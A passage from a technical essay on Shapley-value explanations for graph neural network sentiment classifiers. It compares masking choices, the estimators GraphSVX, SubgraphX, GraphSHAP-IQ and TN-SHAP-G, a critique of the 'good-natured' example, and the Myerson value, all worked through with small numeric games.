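A phrase can also be a single player. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) describe this for molecules in *TN-SHAP-G*, with rings or functional groups as the players. Suppose "not" and "bad" form one player in the three-word game. The non-empty coalitions are then "good" at 0.4, "not bad" at 0.2 and the full set at 0.5. "Good" contributes 0.4 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so it scores 0.35, as it did under the Owen value, and the phrase scores 0.15. With three separate players, "good" scored 0.25 and the other two words shared 0.25. The difference comes from coalitions that contain only one of "not" and "bad", mainly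 "good" with "not", which is worth −0.3. Merging the two words removes those coalitions. Someone who thinks "good" has too little credit can therefore raise its score by redrawing the players, which is a good reason to choose them before looking at any scores.

### Probability or logit

Like Zhang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues divide up a probability in SubgraphX, their 2021 explanation method. Muschalik and colleagues prefer the logit, the class score before the softmax, because separate effects add up on that scale.

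Suppose two words each raise the logit for "positive" by 2 relative to "negative", whether or not the other is present, and the two classes start out level. The probability of "positive" is 0.5 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. On the logit scale, each word scores 2 and there is no interaction. On the probability scale, each word adds 0.38 alone but the pair adds only 0.48, an interaction of −0.28. The softmax alone produces this interaction, because a probability already near 1 can rise only slightly. A word like "good" can therefore get a small probability score when other words already make the sentence strongly positive.

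The probability is still a valid choice, because it is the number the user sees and it keeps every score between −1 and 1. Logit scores can also be misleading, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A word that raises the logits for "positive" and "negative" by 1 each gets a score of 1 for "positive" without changing either probability. With two classes, dividing the difference between the two logits among the words avoids this. On either scale, every coalition has to be scored for the same class, the one the network predicted for the full sentence.

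The choice of zero point does not affect how the words rank. Deleting every word leaves no graph to run the model on, so v of the empty set is defined as 0. If Zhang and colleagues subtracted a different average from the other coalitions' probabilities, all of those values would shift by the same amount. By symmetry, every word's Shapley value would then shift by an equal share of that amount.

### Making a word absent

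The masking determines what the network receives when a linking word is missing. For example, if the parser links "good" to "bad" and "bad" to "not", the coalition of "good" and "not" is missing the linking word "bad".

| Masking | What happens to "bad" | Can "good" and "not" exchange messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the node | The word and its links disappear | No |
| Isolate the node | The word stays but loses its links | No |
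| Replace the features | Zeros or averages replace the word's vector, and its links stay | Yes, through "bad", if the network has at least two layers |

Deleting a node on the path between "not" and "good" breaks that path, so the two words can affect the prediction jointly only in the readout. If the node's features are replaced instead, messages can still pass through the blank node.

The "a good film" example has the same shape, with "film" in the middle. "Film" started at 0 there, so zero-feature masking leaves its input unchanged. After two rounds, "good" is at 0.42, "film" at 0.34 and "a" at 0.17. If we delete "film" instead, "good" has no neighbours left, so its d falls to 1 and its value stays at 1, while "a" stays at 0. With a maximum readout, the coalition of "a" and "good" therefore gives 1 under deletion and 0.42 under zero masking.

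Duval and Malliaros (2021) introduced isolation, which cuts an absent node's links, in *GraphSVX*, a method designed mainly for predictions about a single node. For those predictions, isolation removes the absent node's influence completely because its features can't reach the node being predicted. In a sentence classifier, the readout would still pool the isolated word, so the user also has to blank the word's features.

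Duval and Malliaros regard the broken path as a defect, because a distant node loses its indirect influence when a coalition includes it but not the nodes in between. They therefore restore one shortest path and give the nodes on it average features, although the pseudocode in their appendix copies the features of the explained node. Zhang and colleagues would instead give such a coalition no weight. Keeping the path open shows what the network would do if it knew the grammar of the sentence but could not read "bad". Deletion roughly approximates what it would do if nobody had written "bad", since a parser given the shorter sentence might have linked the remaining words to each other.

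The usual argument for feature replacement is that it leaves the graph's structure unchanged. Yuan and colleagues choose it because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes, and Muschalik and colleagues add that networks trained on particular structures, such as molecules, do badly on isolated fragments. The argument is weaker for GraphSST2, where many of the training graphs are short phrases, so a connected fragment of a sentence should be fairly similar to them. But a parser always produces a connected tree, so a graph with "good" and "not" as two unconnected nodes would be as unlike the training graphs as isolated atoms are unlike molecules.

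The choice of replacement features also affects the scores. Muschalik and colleagues use the average features of the nodes in the graph being explained. In a three-word sentence, each word contributes a third of that average, so when "good" is removed, the replacement for every removed word still includes some of its features. Using zeros avoids this, but a vector of zeros may be unlike any word in the network's training data.

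Some evidence suggests that these choices matter. Heidari and Rabusseau tried three feature replacements on small molecules. The standard deviation of the coalition values was about 0.20 with average features and 0.24 with zeros, but 6.45 with ones. They also found the game harder to approximate with deletion than with feature replacement, which they attributed to the changes in message passing. Neither test compares the Shapley values themselves across maskings, so it is still unclear how often changing the masking reverses a ranking.

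### Exact values and random orders

Once v is fixed, the exact calculation is simple. We run the network once on each of the 2ⁿ coalitions and store the results. Every marginal contribution is then the difference between two stored results. A ten-word sentence takes 1,024 runs, and the average GraphSST2 graph has about ten words, so much of that dataset needs no estimation. Twenty words take about a million runs, and thirty take about a billion.

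The simplest estimator draws random orders of the words. For each order, it adds the words one at a time, runs the network after each addition, and records the change in output. An order of n words takes n runs and gives one marginal contribution per word. The average of a word's contributions over many orders approaches its Shapley value.

The number of orders needed depends on how close the scores are. In the three-word game, "good" scores 0.15 higher than "bad" on average, but in individual orders the gap ranges from −1.1 to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.71. After 25 random orders, the standard error of the gap is 0.14, nearly as large as the gap itself, and roughly one run in seven would rank "bad" above "good". With 100 orders, the standard error falls to 0.07 and a reversal becomes rare. A three-word game has only six orders, so sampling is unnecessary, but the same arithmetic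 applies to long sentences, where a surprising ranking may be just sampling error.

### GraphSVX: fitting a linear model to masks

GraphSVX estimates all the scores at once by regression. It adapts KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator from 2017, to graphs. For whole-graph predictions with nodes as players, it works as follows:

1. Draw a set of masks, each a list of ones and zeros that marks the words as present or absent.
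2. Build the masked graph for each one and run the network on it.
3. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the network's output from the ones and zeros.
4. Use each word's coefficient as its score.

With v of the empty set equal to 0, the fit chooses the scores φ that minimise

$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where S runs over the sampled coalitions other than the empty and full sets. For those two, the weight is infinite, which forces the scores to add up to v(N).

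If the sample includes every coalition, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even if the linear model fits poorly. In the three-word game, all six weights are 1/3, and the best fit is 0.25 for "good", 0.10 for "bad" and 0.15 for "not". That model predicts 0.40 for "good" and "not" together, but the true value is −0.3. Although the errors are large, for each word the errors over the coalitions that contain it add up to −0.9. With equal weights and a fixed total for the coefficients, the fit is best when these sums are the same for every word.

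The choice of masks matters when the budget is limited. Duval and Malliaros use most of the budget for the smallest and largest coalitions, which have the largest individual weights, and leave a tenth for random masks. Akkas objects that this neglects the middle sizes. In a ten-word sentence, a coalition of one word has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five, but there are 252 coalitions of five words, and sizes three to seven together hold 39% of the total weight. Akkas therefore samples each size in proportion to its total weight, but this method also doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the scores.

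Regression on too few masks can be very unstable. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a BERT classifier's predictions on 500 Yelp reviews five times, changing only the random seed. They compared the token rankings (tokens are words or pieces of words) from these runs by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

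| Estimator | Rank correlation between seeds | Tokens shared in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 masks, two runs agreed on about one of their top five tokens. The disagreement grew with text length and was already clear at around 20 tokens. The exact figures won't carry over, because BERT is not a GNN and many Yelp reviews are much longer than a GraphSST2 extract. But a heat map from a single sampled run can still be mostly noise, and readers can't tell this by looking at it.

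### SubgraphX: searching for a connected phrase

SubgraphX looks for one connected subgraph that explains the prediction, instead of scoring every word. Starting from the whole graph, it removes a node, keeps the largest connected piece if the removal splits the graph, and repeats until the piece is small enough. There are too many ways to prune a graph to try them all, so Yuan and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which returns to branches that scored well while still trying less-explored ones. They make 20 passes down the search tree and keep the best-scoring small subgraph.

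To score a candidate, SubgraphX treats it as a single player, with the nearby nodes as the other players. It draws a coalition of those nodes, sets the features of every absent node to zero, and measures how much the predicted probability rises when the candidate joins. The score is the average over 100 draws. This average estimates a Shapley value only if each coalition consists of the players that come before the candidate in a random ordering. Including each player with probability 1/2 would estimate the Banzhaf value instead.

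In a network with L layers, a word is nearby if it is within L links of the candidate. Words farther away stay blank throughout. If a 20-word sentence has a three-word candidate and eight nearby words, those eight can form 256 coalitions, compared with 131,072 for all 17 words outside the candidate.

Within the range, the same Shapley formula applies to nine players, the candidate and the eight words. Each one-word coalition gets a weight of 1/72, whether that word is a direct neighbour of the candidate or three links away. The graph determines which words are players, but it does not affect how their coalitions are weighted. The coalitions also don't have to be connected, although the candidate does.

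Dropping players is harmless if they never affect the candidate's marginal contribution. All orders of the remaining players are still equally likely, so the average stays the same. But a range of L links is too short to guarantee this. In a three-layer network, two words six links apart can interact because messages from both can reach a word halfway between them. A non-linear readout can make even more distant words interact. The limit is therefore an approximation, and nobody seems to have measured how good it is for sentence classifiers.

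Limiting the range of the coalitions saves time. On 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule with the limit and 865 seconds when the coalitions came from the whole graph. The explanations had similar fidelity, which is the drop in probability when the chosen nodes are removed. Each draw takes two runs of the network either way, so most of the 11-fold saving comes from the number of draws, which Yuan and colleagues set at 100 with the limit and 1,000 without it. The limit therefore saves this time only to the extent that a game with fewer players needs fewer draws.

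### GraphSHAP-IQ: exact values from short-range interactions

For some networks the message-passing range gives exact scores. Muschalik and colleagues use their result on interactions, that with a linear readout a group of words has none unless some node lies within ℓ links of every member, to build an algorithm called GraphSHAP-IQ. Every group that can interact fits inside the ℓ-link neighbourhood of some node, and so does every subset of that group. It is therefore enough to run the network on the coalitions that fit inside a neighbourhood. From those values the algorithm computes each group's interaction and splits it equally among the members, as in the table of interactions for the three-word game. The number of runs is at most

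$$\sum_{i\in N}2^{|N_i|}$$

where N_i is the set of nodes within ℓ links of node i, including i. The cost is exponential in the size of the neighbourhoods, but for neighbourhoods of a fixed size it grows only in proportion to the length of the sentence.

For a 30-atom molecule used as an example in the GraphSHAP-IQ paper, the full table would need 2³⁰ runs, about a billion, while GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693. The reduction was smaller for deeper networks. On the mutagenicity dataset containing that molecule, it was around 100,000-fold with one layer and 100-fold with three.

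Their experiments cover molecules, proteins and a water network, but no text. For a sentence, the reduction in runs would depend on the shape of its parse tree. If 20 words formed a chain, a three-layer network would need 960 runs instead of about a million. If 19 words all depended on the same verb, the verb's neighbourhood would include the whole sentence, and the number of runs would not fall even with one layer. Real parses fall between these extremes, and in a ten-word sentence three links often reach most of the words.

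The result requires a linear readout, which the network of Zhang and colleagues lacks. It also requires the output to be a logit, because the softmax creates interactions at any distance, like the −0.28 above. Muschalik and colleagues prove the result for feature replacement and say it extends to any masking that leaves a node's final vector unaffected by words outside its range. Deletion in a GCN does not quite meet this condition, because removing a word changes the d of its neighbours, and so the strength of their messages, which extends the removed word's influence by one link. With an average readout, deletion also changes the number of nodes in the average, which affects every word at once.

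Dense neighbourhoods limit where GraphSHAP-IQ is practical. Heidari and Rabusseau ran it on a 36-atom molecule whose largest neighbourhood had 13 atoms, which took 17,037 runs and 13 seconds. A 47-atom molecule with a neighbourhood of 17 took 286,782 runs and more than 15 minutes.

### TN-SHAP-G: a surrogate shaped like the graph

Heidari and Rabusseau avoid the large table differently. They run the network on a modest sample of coalitions, fit a simpler function, called a surrogate, that predicts v for all the others, and compute the surrogate's Shapley values exactly. Their surrogate is a tensor network, a set of small tables joined in the same pattern as the graph.

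Each word has its own table, with one half for "present" and the other for "absent". Each link is an index shared between tables, with a few possible settings, often eight in the experiments. To predict v(S), the surrogate selects the half of each word's table that matches whether the word is in S, multiplies the matching entries together for every combination of link settings, and adds up the products. Information about one word can influence another only through the links between them, and the number of settings limits how much can pass. This works well if most interactions are local, but a word with many links needs a large table. Five links with eight settings each require 65,536 entries, and verbs often have several dependents.

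The Shapley values then come from an integral. Let g_u(t) be the average marginal contribution of word u when every other word is present with probability t, independently of the rest. Then

$$\phi_u=\int_0^1 g_u(t)\,dt$$

For "good" in the three-word game, the other words are both absent with probability (1 − t)², only "bad" or only "not" is present with probability t(1 − t) each, and both are present with probability t². This gives

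$$g(t)=0.4(1-t)^2+(0.4-0.3)\,t(1-t)+0.3\,t^2=0.4-0.7t+0.6t^2$$

The integral from 0 to 1 is 0.4 − 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.25, the same Shapley value as before. With n words, g_u is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so its values at n points determine it. The surrogate supplies those values without running the original network again.

On mutagenicity graphs with at most 20 nodes, TN-SHAP-G's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 with the exact Shapley values, where 1 means that the two lists of scores are proportional. To pass 0.95, TN-SHAP-G needed about 50 runs of the network, compared with 500 for random orders and 5,000 for SHAP-IQ, a general sampling method for interactions. Scores can pass 0.95 and still rank two words in the wrong order. Swapping the scores of "bad" and "not" in the three-word game gives a similarity of 0.97 with the correct scores, so checking which of two words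 ranks higher needs a stricter test.

Fitting the surrogate also takes time. In one comparison on 20 graphs, GraphSHAP-IQ computed a single explanation faster on every graph, and its scores were exact. TN-SHAP-G was faster on most graphs only at 50 repeated queries of the same graph. The comparison reran GraphSHAP-IQ for each query, although a user could store its interactions. The surrogate is more useful where GraphSHAP-IQ runs out of memory, as it did on all four large protein graphs in another test. A graph transformer, whose attention connects distant nodes directly, was harder to imitate, and the similarity fell to 0.915. The experiments did not include sentences, where a maximum readout might also make the model harder to imitate.

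### A procedure for one sentence

For a sentence classifier, the following order of work avoids most of the problems above.

1. Choose the players, the output and the masking, and write them down before computing anything. Words, the difference between the two logits, and average features are reasonable defaults. Use deletion and probabilities to reproduce the setting of Zhang and colleagues.
2. Run the network on the full sentence and on the empty coalition. The difference is the amount to divide. If it is close to zero, the individual scores may be large numbers that cancel, and percentages of the total will mean little.
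3. For up to about 15 words (32,768 runs), enumerate every coalition and keep the table. Any other rule for dividing the same v can then reuse it at no extra cost.
4. For a longer sentence, use GraphSHAP-IQ if the readout is linear, the output is a logit and the largest neighbourhood has no more than about 15 words. Otherwise, sample random orders.
5. Check that the scores add up to the amount from step 2. A mismatch points to a mistake in the set-up, such as a class that changed between coalitions. A match says nothing about sampling error, because the contributions in every random order add up to the total automatically, and KernelSHAP imposes the total as a constraint.
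6. If the scores come from sampling, repeat the calculation with several seeds. Look at the gap between the words in question as well as the overall ranking, and add samples until the gap is several times its standard error.
7. Repeat the calculation with a different masking. If "good" ranks first with average features and third with deletion, report both results, because the ranking then depends on how the user made the other words absent.

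## The word "good" that received too little credit

The main evidence that Shapley values undercredit positive words in sentence graphs is one line from GraphSST2, "is still quite good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". Zhang and colleagues use it to argue against the Shapley value. They also report that a Shapley-based method gave "good" about a third of the score their own method gave it. A positive word can lose credit in the way they describe, but the two scores are weak evidence that "good" did.

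### The sentence and the argument

The graph has 15 nodes because "good-natured" is split into "good", the hyphen and "natured". The parse that Zhang and colleagues draw has edges between "good" and "bad" and between "bad" and "not", but none between "good" and "not". *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Structure-Aware Cooperative Games* (Zhang, Shah and colleagues, 2022), another version of the same paper, also mentions edges from "good" to "is" and "quite".

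If the network correctly classifies the sentence as positive, a person explaining that label would point to "good" and "not a bad". But the Shapley value of "good" is an average that includes the case where "good" joins a coalition containing only "not". "Not good" is negative, so "good" makes a negative contribution there, which lowers its average. Zhang and colleagues object that the sentence connects the two words only through "bad". They would drop this coalition and let "not" affect "good" only when "bad" is also present. "Not" would then be tied more closely to "bad", and "good" would keep more of its credit.

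The three-word game has the same structure, and the effect there is large. Each 0.3 drop in v("good", "not") lowers the score of "good" by 0.05. In a 15-word sentence, the coalition that contains only "not" has a weight of 1/210 in the Shapley value of "good". If "good" contributed 0.5 less to that coalition, its score would fall by about 0.002. So the argument holds only if "not" also reduces the contribution of "good" to many larger coalitions, such as "not", "way" and "hour". Together, the coalitions that contain "not" but lack "bad" have a weight of 1/6, because "not" comes first, "good" second and "bad" third in one order out of six. In all of them, "good" and "not" lie in separate pieces of the graph, because a tree has only one path between any two words, and the path between these two runs through "bad".

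The argument also depends on the parse. Under Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, "not", "a" and "bad" would normally all depend on "way". "Not" and "bad" would then be connected only if "way" was present. A rule against unconnected coalitions would therefore exclude "not bad", the combination most important to the argument.

### Two scores for one word

Zhang and colleagues report that "good" received a normalised score of 0.0371 from GraphSVX, which estimates Shapley values, and 0.1152 from their own method, GStarX, which uses the HN value.

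Both methods give "good" some credit. If the paper normalised these scores by dividing each by the total, as it does elsewhere, an equal share among 15 nodes would be 0.067. "Good" would then be below an equal share under GraphSVX and above it under GStarX. It also couldn't have ranked first under GraphSVX, because normalised scores add up to 1, and 15 scores of 0.0371 or less add up to at most 0.56. The two scores don't show how many words ranked above "good" under GraphSVX, whether "bad" was one of them, or whether "good" ranked first under GStarX.

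The larger problem is that the two methods differ in more than the value they use.

The first difference is the estimator. GraphSVX's sampled regression can give quite different scores with different random seeds. GStarX computes exact scores only for graphs of up to ten nodes, and this sentence has 15. For larger graphs, it samples as many fragments as the graph has nodes, each with fewer than ten nodes, and averages each word's score over the fragments that contain it. If every word is equally likely to be drawn, "good" appears in at most about nine of the 15 fragments. So neither 0.0371 nor 0.1152 is an exact value for the full sentence. Sampling wasn't really necessary, since 15 nodes are few enough for a complete table.

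The masking may differ as well. GStarX deletes absent words, while GraphSVX isolates them, and Duval and Malliaros say the same principle applies when the prediction is about a whole graph. Unless the code also blanks the isolated word's features, masking "good" would stop its messages to other words without removing "good" itself from the prediction. Its marginal contributions could then be too small in every coalition, including the connected ones, and replacing the Shapley value with a different one would not fix that. Zhang and colleagues adapted the official GraphSVX code, so anyone repeating the comparison should check how that code treats absent words in whole-graph predictions.

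Normalisation adds another uncertainty. A raw score of 0.02 becomes 0.0371 if all the scores add up to about 0.54, and 0.1152 if they add up to about 0.17. Exact Shapley values and exact HN values for a connected sentence both add up to v(N), but averages over fragments don't have to. Part of the gap could therefore come from the scores of the other 14 nodes.

The claim that "good" received too little credit rests on intuition about which words matter to a person, and a network can rely on different ones, as the case of the actors' names showed. The intuition is also not very clear for this sentence. A reader would give the credit to "good-natured", which the graph splits into three nodes, and an attribution method could reasonably give some of it to "natured". "Good-natured" and "not a bad way" may also each be enough for a positive prediction. Both would then score less than they would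 alone, like "wonderful" and "moving" in the earlier example, even if "not good" played no part.

No one seems to have independently reported the same failure, in which a sentiment word receives too little credit because of a "not" elsewhere in the sentence. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) repeat the general complaint that Shapley scores may not reflect a node's true importance in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, but they cite Zhang and colleagues for it.

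### How unconnected words affect each other

If better calculations confirmed the low score, it could still accurately describe the network. With the other 13 nodes deleted, "good" and "not" exchange no messages, but the readout still combines their vectors.

A small invented example shows how a maximum readout can turn this pair negative. Each word has a final vector of three numbers, and the readout takes the larger number in each position. The last layer then subtracts the second and third of these numbers from the first, which gives the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative".

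| Words present | Pooled vector | Logit difference | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (3, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| "not" | (3, 3, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| both, unconnected | (3, 3, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |

Both words have a 3 in the first position, which favours "positive", and taking the maximum counts it only once. The numbers that count against "positive" are in different positions, so the maximum keeps both. If v is the probability minus 0.5, "good" scores 0.38 alone, "not" scores 0, and the pair scores −0.23. The pair scores lower because the two vectors happen to overlap in a position that favours "positive", not because the calculation involves anything like an understanding of negation. Overlap in the other positions would push the result the other way.

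An average readout can also produce an interaction. It would give the pair a logit difference of 1, because "not" makes up half of the average and so halves the effect of "good". The softmax then adds further interactions.

Muschalik and colleagues trained two versions of a two-layer GCN on mutagenicity data, one with a linear readout and one with a small neural network as the readout. Both performed about equally well, but the long-range interactions appeared only with the neural network readout. They warn that several explanation methods, including those of Zhang and colleagues and Bui and colleagues, implicitly treat such interactions as negligible. However, the simpler explanations, which cover only single atoms and pairs, looked similar for both versions, so interactions through the readout may not always change the scores much.

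If the network gives "good" and "not" together a score of −0.23, a Shapley value that counts that score describes v correctly. Replacing −0.23 with 0.38, the sum of the two words' separate scores, uses a number that the network never produced for the pair.

Bui and colleagues also distrust the −0.23 because the network isn't trained on disconnected graphs like this one, and its output for them may bias the scores. This objection seems stronger than the one about the missing edge, because the output may not be relevant to normal sentences. But it doesn't show that the sum is right. Adding the separate scores assumes that unconnected pieces have independent effects, and there is no reason to expect that from a network with a maximum readout and a softmax.

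The objection also applies mainly to deletion, because it depends on the premise that messages cannot pass between "good" and "not" without "bad". With feature replacement, they still pass through the blank node for "bad". In the full sentence, the same path lets "not" influence the final vector at "good", so some effect of "not" on "good" may belong in a faithful explanation.

### Other examples that look similar

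In three other examples from the two papers, an explanation also leaves out an important part of the input. Most of what went wrong relates to how a method turns scores into an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues show a negative sentence in which SubgraphX leaves out the word "lameness". SubgraphX has to return one connected piece of the graph, but the important words form two separate groups. Reaching "lameness" would have meant including at least three more words, mostly neutral ones, and the explanation's size was limited. Replacing the Shapley value would not remove this constraint, because SubgraphX could give "lameness" a very high score and still be unable to select it together with the other group.

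In the second example, the molecule with nitro groups, the oxygen atoms alone gave a higher probability of "mutagenic" than the complete groups did. GStarX selected only those oxygen atoms. Three of the methods it was compared with could not have done so, whatever value they used to assign credit. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer select edges, so they can't pick an oxygen atom without the atom it is bonded to. SubgraphX can select only a connected piece, and it captured just one nitro group. GraphSVX scores atoms separately and could have selected the oxygen atoms alone, so its failure to do so might reflect the Shapley value, but it might equally reflect the estimator or the masking.

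This example also fits badly with the argument about "good". Without the nitrogen, the oxygen atoms are unconnected, so the evidence for this explanation is the network's output on a disconnected graph. If that output counts as a sign of what the network uses, it is hard to rule out "not" and "good" because they are unconnected. The paper's opening figure uses a molecule of this kind to suggest that graph-based scores make the nitrogen atom's importance easier to recognise, yet GStarX's explanation leaves the nitrogen out. For a different network and a related dataset, Muschalik and colleagues found that the largest contributions came from interactions along the bonds in the nitro group, not from the nitrogen atom itself. A method that scores atoms individually has to divide each such interaction between the two bonded atoms, and small differences in the division can decide which atom gets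 selected.

The third example comes from Bui and colleagues, whose method, MAGE, scores pairs of words with an index related to the Myerson value and then searches for several connected groups with strong interactions. In one GraphSST2 sentence, it highlights the main verb, "deserves", which the baselines miss. The baselines in their sentiment experiments are SubgraphX, GStarX, the gradient-based GradCAM, and SAME, another search based on the Shapley value. If GStarX missed "deserves" too, then giving no weight to unconnected coalitions was not enough to find it. MAGE uses a different score, a different search, and pairs instead of single words, so the example can't show which change helped.

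Bui and colleagues did run one test that isolates the effect of the index. They kept the search the same and replaced their index with the Shapley-Taylor index, a version of the Shapley value for groups. The graphs were synthetic, each with a planted pattern for the method to find. F1 measures overlap with the planted pattern and reaches 1 for a perfect match. On one dataset, it was 0.71 with the Shapley-Taylor index and 0.86 with theirs, and on a second it was 0.64 and 0.83. This is much better evidence about the choice of index than "deserves" is, but the words that decide a sentence's sentiment often aren't connected, as the planted patterns were designed to be. Bui and colleagues also show MAGE's output for a few more sentences, including "breaks its little neck trying to perform entertaining tricks". The highlighted phrases look sensible, but the paper gives no Shapley explanation of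 the same sentences to compare them with.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A user who finds a low score for a word like "good" can check with fairly little computation whether unconnected coalitions caused it. The first check is to run the network on "good" alone, on "not" alone and on the pair, deleting the absent words each time. If v("good", "not") is close to v("good") + v("not"), the pair has no interaction to explain. In the three-word game, the difference between these two values is the interaction of −0.7.

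Unlike the Shapley ranking, this comparison is sensitive to the zero point. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the sum subtracts the dataset's average probability twice, while the score for the pair subtracts it once. If that average were 0.6, a neutral word with a probability of 0.5 would score −0.1 alone, and every extra unconnected neutral word would lower the sum by another 0.1. It is worth checking that a word like "an" scores about 0 by itself before reading much into the gap.

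Repeating the comparison with the logit difference shows whether the softmax causes the gap. The empty sentence must have a logit difference of zero, or the user has to subtract a baseline from each result. In the example with the maximum readout, the pair has a logit difference of −1 while the separate words add up to 2, so the gap exists before the softmax. If two words each raise the logit difference by 2 regardless of what else is present, the gap appears only in the probabilities.

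Since the pair alone has a weight of only 1/210 in a 15-word sentence, the next check should cover all the coalitions. The user takes every marginal contribution of "good" and sorts it into one of four groups, according to whether "not" and "bad" were already present. Averaging within each group, with the usual Shapley weights, gives four numbers that determine the score:

$$\phi_{\text{good}}=\tfrac13 A_{\text{neither}}+\tfrac16 A_{\text{bad}}+\tfrac16 A_{\text{not}}+\tfrac13 A_{\text{both}}$$

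Here A is the average contribution of "good" in each group. The formula is exact for a sentence of any length, because the relative order of these three words is equally likely to be any of six. It also works with sampled orders, apart from sampling error. In the three-word game each group holds a single contribution:

| | "not" absent | "not" present |
|---|---|---|
| "bad" absent | 0.4 | −0.3 |
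| "bad" present | 0.4 | 0.3 |

When "bad" is absent, "not" lowers the contribution of "good" by 0.7. When "bad" is present and connects the two words, "not" lowers it by only 0.1. Zhang and colleagues describe this pattern, in which most of the loss comes from coalitions where the words are unconnected. If the drop were about the same in both rows, "not" would be weakening "good" even when the graph connects them, which would be worth reporting as a property of the network. If all four numbers were low, the cause would more likely be redundancy with other positive words, a probability already close to 1, or masking that fails to remove "good".

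The last step is to compute the Shapley value and its alternative from one table, with the same masking, the same output and no sampling, so that only the choice of value differs. In the three-word game, changing the score of one unconnected coalition from −0.3 to 0.4 and leaving every other entry alone raises the Shapley value of "good" from 0.25 to 0.37.

A simple test can check whether two programs differ only in the value they compute. Zhang and colleagues note in a 2023 talk that the HN value equals the Shapley value when every node is linked to every other, and the same is true of the Myerson value. The user can therefore give the alternative rule a fully connected graph while keeping the table from the real graph. If the scores don't match the Shapley values, the programs differ in something else, a problem that could also have affected the comparison between 0.0371 and 0.1152.

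Running the same comparison on many sentences would show whether "good" was an unusual case. The most informative sentences have a "not" attached to one sentiment word and a second sentiment word elsewhere. Most GraphSST2 extracts are short enough for a complete table.

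## Rescoring disconnected word groups with the Myerson value

The Myerson value keeps the Shapley formula but changes some of the scores that go into it. Myerson proposed it in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977) for players who can cooperate only if they can communicate, where a graph shows who is in contact with whom. When the players are the words of a sentence, the parse serves as this graph.

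Rescoring a coalition means splitting it into its connected components, the maximal sets of words linked by edges inside the coalition, and adding up their separate scores:

$$v^G(S)=\sum_{T\in S/G}v(T)$$

Here S/G is the set of components of S. A connected coalition has only one component, so it keeps the score the network gave it. The Myerson value of a word is its Shapley value in the rescored game.

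### The three-word game on a path

If the parser links "good" to "bad" and "bad" to "not", the only unconnected coalition is "good" with "not". Its score changes from −0.3 to 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, and the other six scores stay the same.

| | "good" | "bad" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Myerson value | 0.367 | −0.133 | 0.267 |

For "good", the calculation is 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.3. Only the third term differs from before, because adding "good" to "not" now raises the score by 0.4 instead of lowering it by 0.3.

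"Bad" loses the most credit, because adding it to the other two words now raises the model's score only from 0.4 to 0.5, instead of from −0.3 to 0.5. Its attribution turns negative, which may not suit a reader who sees "not a bad way" as praise. A reader who thinks of "bad" as a negative word that "not" reverses may prefer the new attributions.

A score of −0.9 for "good" and "not" together put "bad" well ahead of "good" under the Shapley value, but it would leave the Myerson scores unchanged. "Good" therefore doesn't lose credit because of an output that may mean little. However, two networks with very different outputs for the pair can also get identical explanations.

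The full sentence still scores 0.5, so the −0.7 interaction between "good" and "not" moves to the group of all three words, whose own interaction falls from 0.6 to −0.1. The Shapley value splits the −0.7 equally between "good" and "not", but the Myerson value splits it equally among all three words, so "bad" loses 0.233 because of an interaction between the other two.

This happens in every parse tree. *An Axiomatization of the Myerson Value* (Selçuk and Suzuki, 2014) proves a lemma for graphs in general, which implies that on a tree the Myerson value splits an unconnected group's interaction equally among all the words in the smallest connected piece that contains the group. If two words are five links apart, the four words between them get two thirds of the pair's interaction.

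Those words may have no effect on the network's score. For example, suppose each word in "not a bad" is linked to the next, and "a" never changes the score, so "not" and "bad" together score 0.2 with or without it. The Shapley value gives "not" 0.3, "a" 0 and "bad" −0.1. The Myerson value gives "not" 0.2, "a" 0.2 and "bad" −0.2. The word "a" gets as much credit as "not" because it connects "not" to "bad" in the graph. The Myerson value therefore breaks the null player axiom as applied to the network's original scores.

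The Myerson value can raise or lower a central word's score, depending on the sign of the interactions. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) treats seven databases as players and puts each in turn at the centre of a star-shaped graph. The central database's Myerson value was always below its Shapley value, because the hub of a star receives a share of every interaction, and the interactions among three or more databases in that game added up to a loss.

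### Two axioms that fix the scores

Myerson showed that only one rule satisfies two conditions. One of them, component efficiency, requires the scores in each connected component of the whole graph to add up to that component's score. A parse tree is connected, so in that case this is ordinary efficiency.

Fairness concerns what happens when a link disappears. If G′ is the graph G without the link between words i and j, and ψ(G) stands for the scores on G, then

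$$\psi_i(G)-\psi_i(G')=\psi_j(G)-\psi_j(G')$$

In words, removing a link changes the scores of the two words it joined by the same amount.

These conditions are enough to work out the scores without averaging over orders. With no links, each word is its own component and gets the score it has alone. If we then link "bad" and "not", their scores must sum to 0.2 and rise equally, so each gains 0.3. Linking "good" and "bad" changes neither score, because their joint score of 0 equals the sum of their separate scores.

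| Links present | "good" | "bad" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| "bad"–"not" | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| "good"–"bad" | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| both | 0.367 | −0.133 | 0.267 |

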